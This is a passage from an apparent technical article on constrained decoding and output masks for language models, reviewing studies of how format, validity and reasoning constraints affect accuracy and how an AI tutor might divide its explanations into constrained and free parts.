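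The writing results are especially relevant to a tutor. Asking for LaTeX lowered writing-quality scores by about 5 to 16 points for the five models tested. Removing the LaTeX commands before grading made little difference, so the markup itself doesn't explain most of the drop. Another language model did the grading, though, and human readers might judge the writing differently.

When the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second pass, it recovered most of the loss in both reasoning and writing. On the reasoning tasks, this improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened two. Hidden reasoning before the answer also improved results on the reasoning tasks, but didn't reliably improve the writing. However, the second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the model may change the content while reformatting.

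### Valid objects with wrong contents

Constraints may harm small models more, because these models are less able to solve a problem and follow a format at the same time. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than two billion parameters on simple tasks such as arithmetic, logic and tracking objects. A mask raised the share of validly formatted answers from 61.5 to 100 per cent but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7 to 11.0 per cent. One of the models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with the mask; without it, about half of its answers had an invalid format.

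In a test of 200 calendar requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to produce a JSON object with the date, time, length, attendee and topic of a meeting. Every object was valid with or without the mask, but accuracy fell from 91.5 per cent without it to 48.0 per cent with it. The error was nearly always in the meeting's length. In one case, a request for 30 minutes became a booking for 180. A calendar would accept that object, so a developer who checked only whether the output was valid would miss the error.

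Ray recommends letting the model solve the task first and imposing the format as late as possible. A version of this scored 91.5 per cent in the calendar test, but that result was inevitable because software had repackaged the unmasked answers. A separate experiment, with four models and fewer examples, is better evidence. The models gave correct, usable answers 40.7 per cent of the time when they reasoned first and 26.8 per cent when a mask permitted only an answer.

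### Why a mask can't hurt a permitted right answer

Under certain conditions, a mask can't reduce accuracy at all. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, an October study of eleven open models, set out these conditions and separated three kinds of constraint:

- **Format constraints** fix the layout, such as a JSON object with an answer field.
- **Validity constraints** exclude answers that can't be right, such as a negative number of apples.
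- **Reasoning constraints** restrict the working that leads to the answer.

The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning are the same with and without the mask, and that the mask permits the right answer. Suppose that this answer consists of the tokens s₁ to s_T. At each step, the mask removes some tokens and divides the probabilities of the rest by their total, Zₜ. This total can't exceed 1, because it is a sum of some of the model's probabilities. The probability of the whole answer under the mask is therefore:

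P_mask(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(answer)

The inequality holds because dividing by a number between 0 and 1 can't make a probability smaller. If the mask removes any token the model might have chosen while writing the right answer, that answer becomes more likely. The result also holds when software always takes the most likely token. If the model would have written the right answer without a mask, each token in that answer is both permitted and the most likely, so the model still writes it.

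The proof doesn't contradict the earlier finding that masks distort a model's preferences. Every valid answer gains, but some gain more than others:

P_mask(A) / P_mask(B) = P(A) / P(B) × Z_B / Z_A

Here Z_A and Z_B are the products of the totals along the two answers. In the earlier shop example, the mask made the right answer, "used soccer shoes", slightly more likely, but it made the wrong answer, "soccer gloves", ten times as likely, so the wrong answer became more likely than the right one.

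The mask is better than accepting whatever the model writes and counting invalid answers as failures, but it can be worse than discarding invalid answers and trying again, which would keep the shoes 5.4 times as likely as the gloves. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking and retrying can give different probabilities.

The proof also casts doubt on the obvious reading of Ray's calendar result. All 200 unmasked objects were valid, so an ideal mask should have removed almost nothing and barely changed accuracy. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points, which suggests that the masking software forbade texts that the validity test accepted, or that something else in the setup differed. For example, JSON permits fields in any order and with various spacing, but masking software may allow only one order and spacing. Ray traced the failures to the length field, but not to a cause in the software.

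### Testing the three kinds of constraint

Nguyen and colleagues' experiments support the proof for format and validity constraints. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names. For Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy, one model correctly listed a, a, d and y, then gave the answer as "aaday". With a mask that required exactly four letters, it answered "aady". Among models that reasoned freely before the mask started, Llama3-8B gained the most from the rule about the number of letters:

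| Mask on the final answer | Four names | Eight names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 15.5% |
| Format only | 53.6% | 15.5% |
| Format and number of letters | 71.0% | 28.7% |

Some of the study's gains from format constraints are less impressive than they look. Gemma2-9B's score on school maths in JSON rose from 0 to 86.7 per cent with a mask, mainly because almost none of its unmasked answers had met the strict format. The researchers counted a correct JSON object as a failure if the model wrapped it in a Markdown code block, which many applications would accept.

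Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition maths by 6.6 points. The proof doesn't cover this case because the constraint changes the reasoning itself. To choose a constraint that helps, a developer would have to know in advance which ways of reasoning lead to right answers, and developers usually don't know this.

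In an explanation of the river puzzle, requiring labels such as "Step" and "Reason" would be a format constraint. Allowing only the two legal boatloads at our learner's position would be a validity constraint, which should help if the process model and the position are right. Requiring the language model to discuss the east bank before the west would be a reasoning constraint, which might help or hurt.

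### Constraints that exclude right answers

Most tasks have many right answers, and if the mask forbids some of them, the proof no longer rules out a loss of accuracy. Suppose that, without the mask, the model has probability a of giving a right answer that the mask permits and probability b of giving one that it forbids. Its accuracy is then a + b. With the mask, its accuracy is at least a, so the loss can be as large as b.

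In June 2026, Biagiola and colleagues measured such losses in programming. They had six models write TypeScript with a mask that was supposed to permit only correctly typed programs. The mask rejected some legal features of the language, including forward references, in which a program uses a function before defining it.

In one task, a model started to call a function named "isPalindrome", which it would have defined further down. The mask blocked this name after "is", so the model completed it as "isNaN", an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program was correctly typed but wrong. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

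Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3 per cent of one set of problems without the mask and 72.3 per cent with it. The researchers then trained the model to write programs that the mask would accept, which narrowed the gap to 4.4 points.

Their TOML experiment shows how small the misfit can be. TOML allows an optional space before an equals sign, so "size = 1" and "size= 1" mean the same thing. The researchers compared a mask for the complete grammar with one that forbade only this space:

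| Model | No mask | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model a lot and didn't harm the strongest. But forbidding one optional space almost completely disabled the strongest model, which usually ran out of time. Forbidding comments or a shorthand for nested keys had almost no effect. The damage depended on how much the model relied on the forbidden feature rather than how much meaning the feature carried.

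CRANE's maths grammar had a similar fault. *Thinking Before Constraining* points out that the grammar permitted "int()", which drops the decimals from a number, but not "round()", which some problems required. Nguyen and colleagues report that their own method improves on CRANE by up to 32 per cent. Part of this improvement may come from a difference in grading, since they marked their own answers by hand but took the earlier results from the CRANE paper.

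A mask built from a process model can have the same fault, for example if the process model stores only one solution to the river puzzle. A mask can also permit every legal crossing but accept only one phrasing for each. If it accepts "one guard and one prisoner east" but not "take a guard and a prisoner back", it may steer a language model away from the right advice it was about to give.

### What to fix in an explanation

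None of these experiments tested explanations of procedures, but they suggest how a tutor could divide the work:

| Part of the explanation | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| The working that leads to the answer | Leave it free, and don't show it to the learner |
| The recommended step | Permit every valid step at the learner's true position, and no others |
| Head counts and other calculated facts | Have software insert them |
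| The content of each reason | Restrict it to the conditions and goals recorded for the step |
| Wording, examples and length | Leave them free, then check any claims they contain |
| JSON or another file format | Add it at the end, preferably with ordinary code |

The model may not reach the right answer unless its working is unconstrained, but then no mask ensures that the working is correct. *Thinking Before Constraining* gives an example in which five dancers repeatedly swap partners and Llama3-8B has to find out who Bob ends up with. The model's final answer, Helga, is right, and the mask correctly turns it into option A. But the working contains several wrong pairings, and by the end both Bob and Claire are dancing with Helga. A tutor that showed this working to a learner would be teaching a false trace, even though the final answer is right.

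Reasons are the hardest part to divide between constrained and free text, because a learner needs both the right content and wording they can understand. A tutor could have the language model choose a reason by its label in the process model, such as the safety condition for the west bank. The mask would limit this choice to a few labels, and the language model could then explain the chosen reason in its own words, subject to a replay check.
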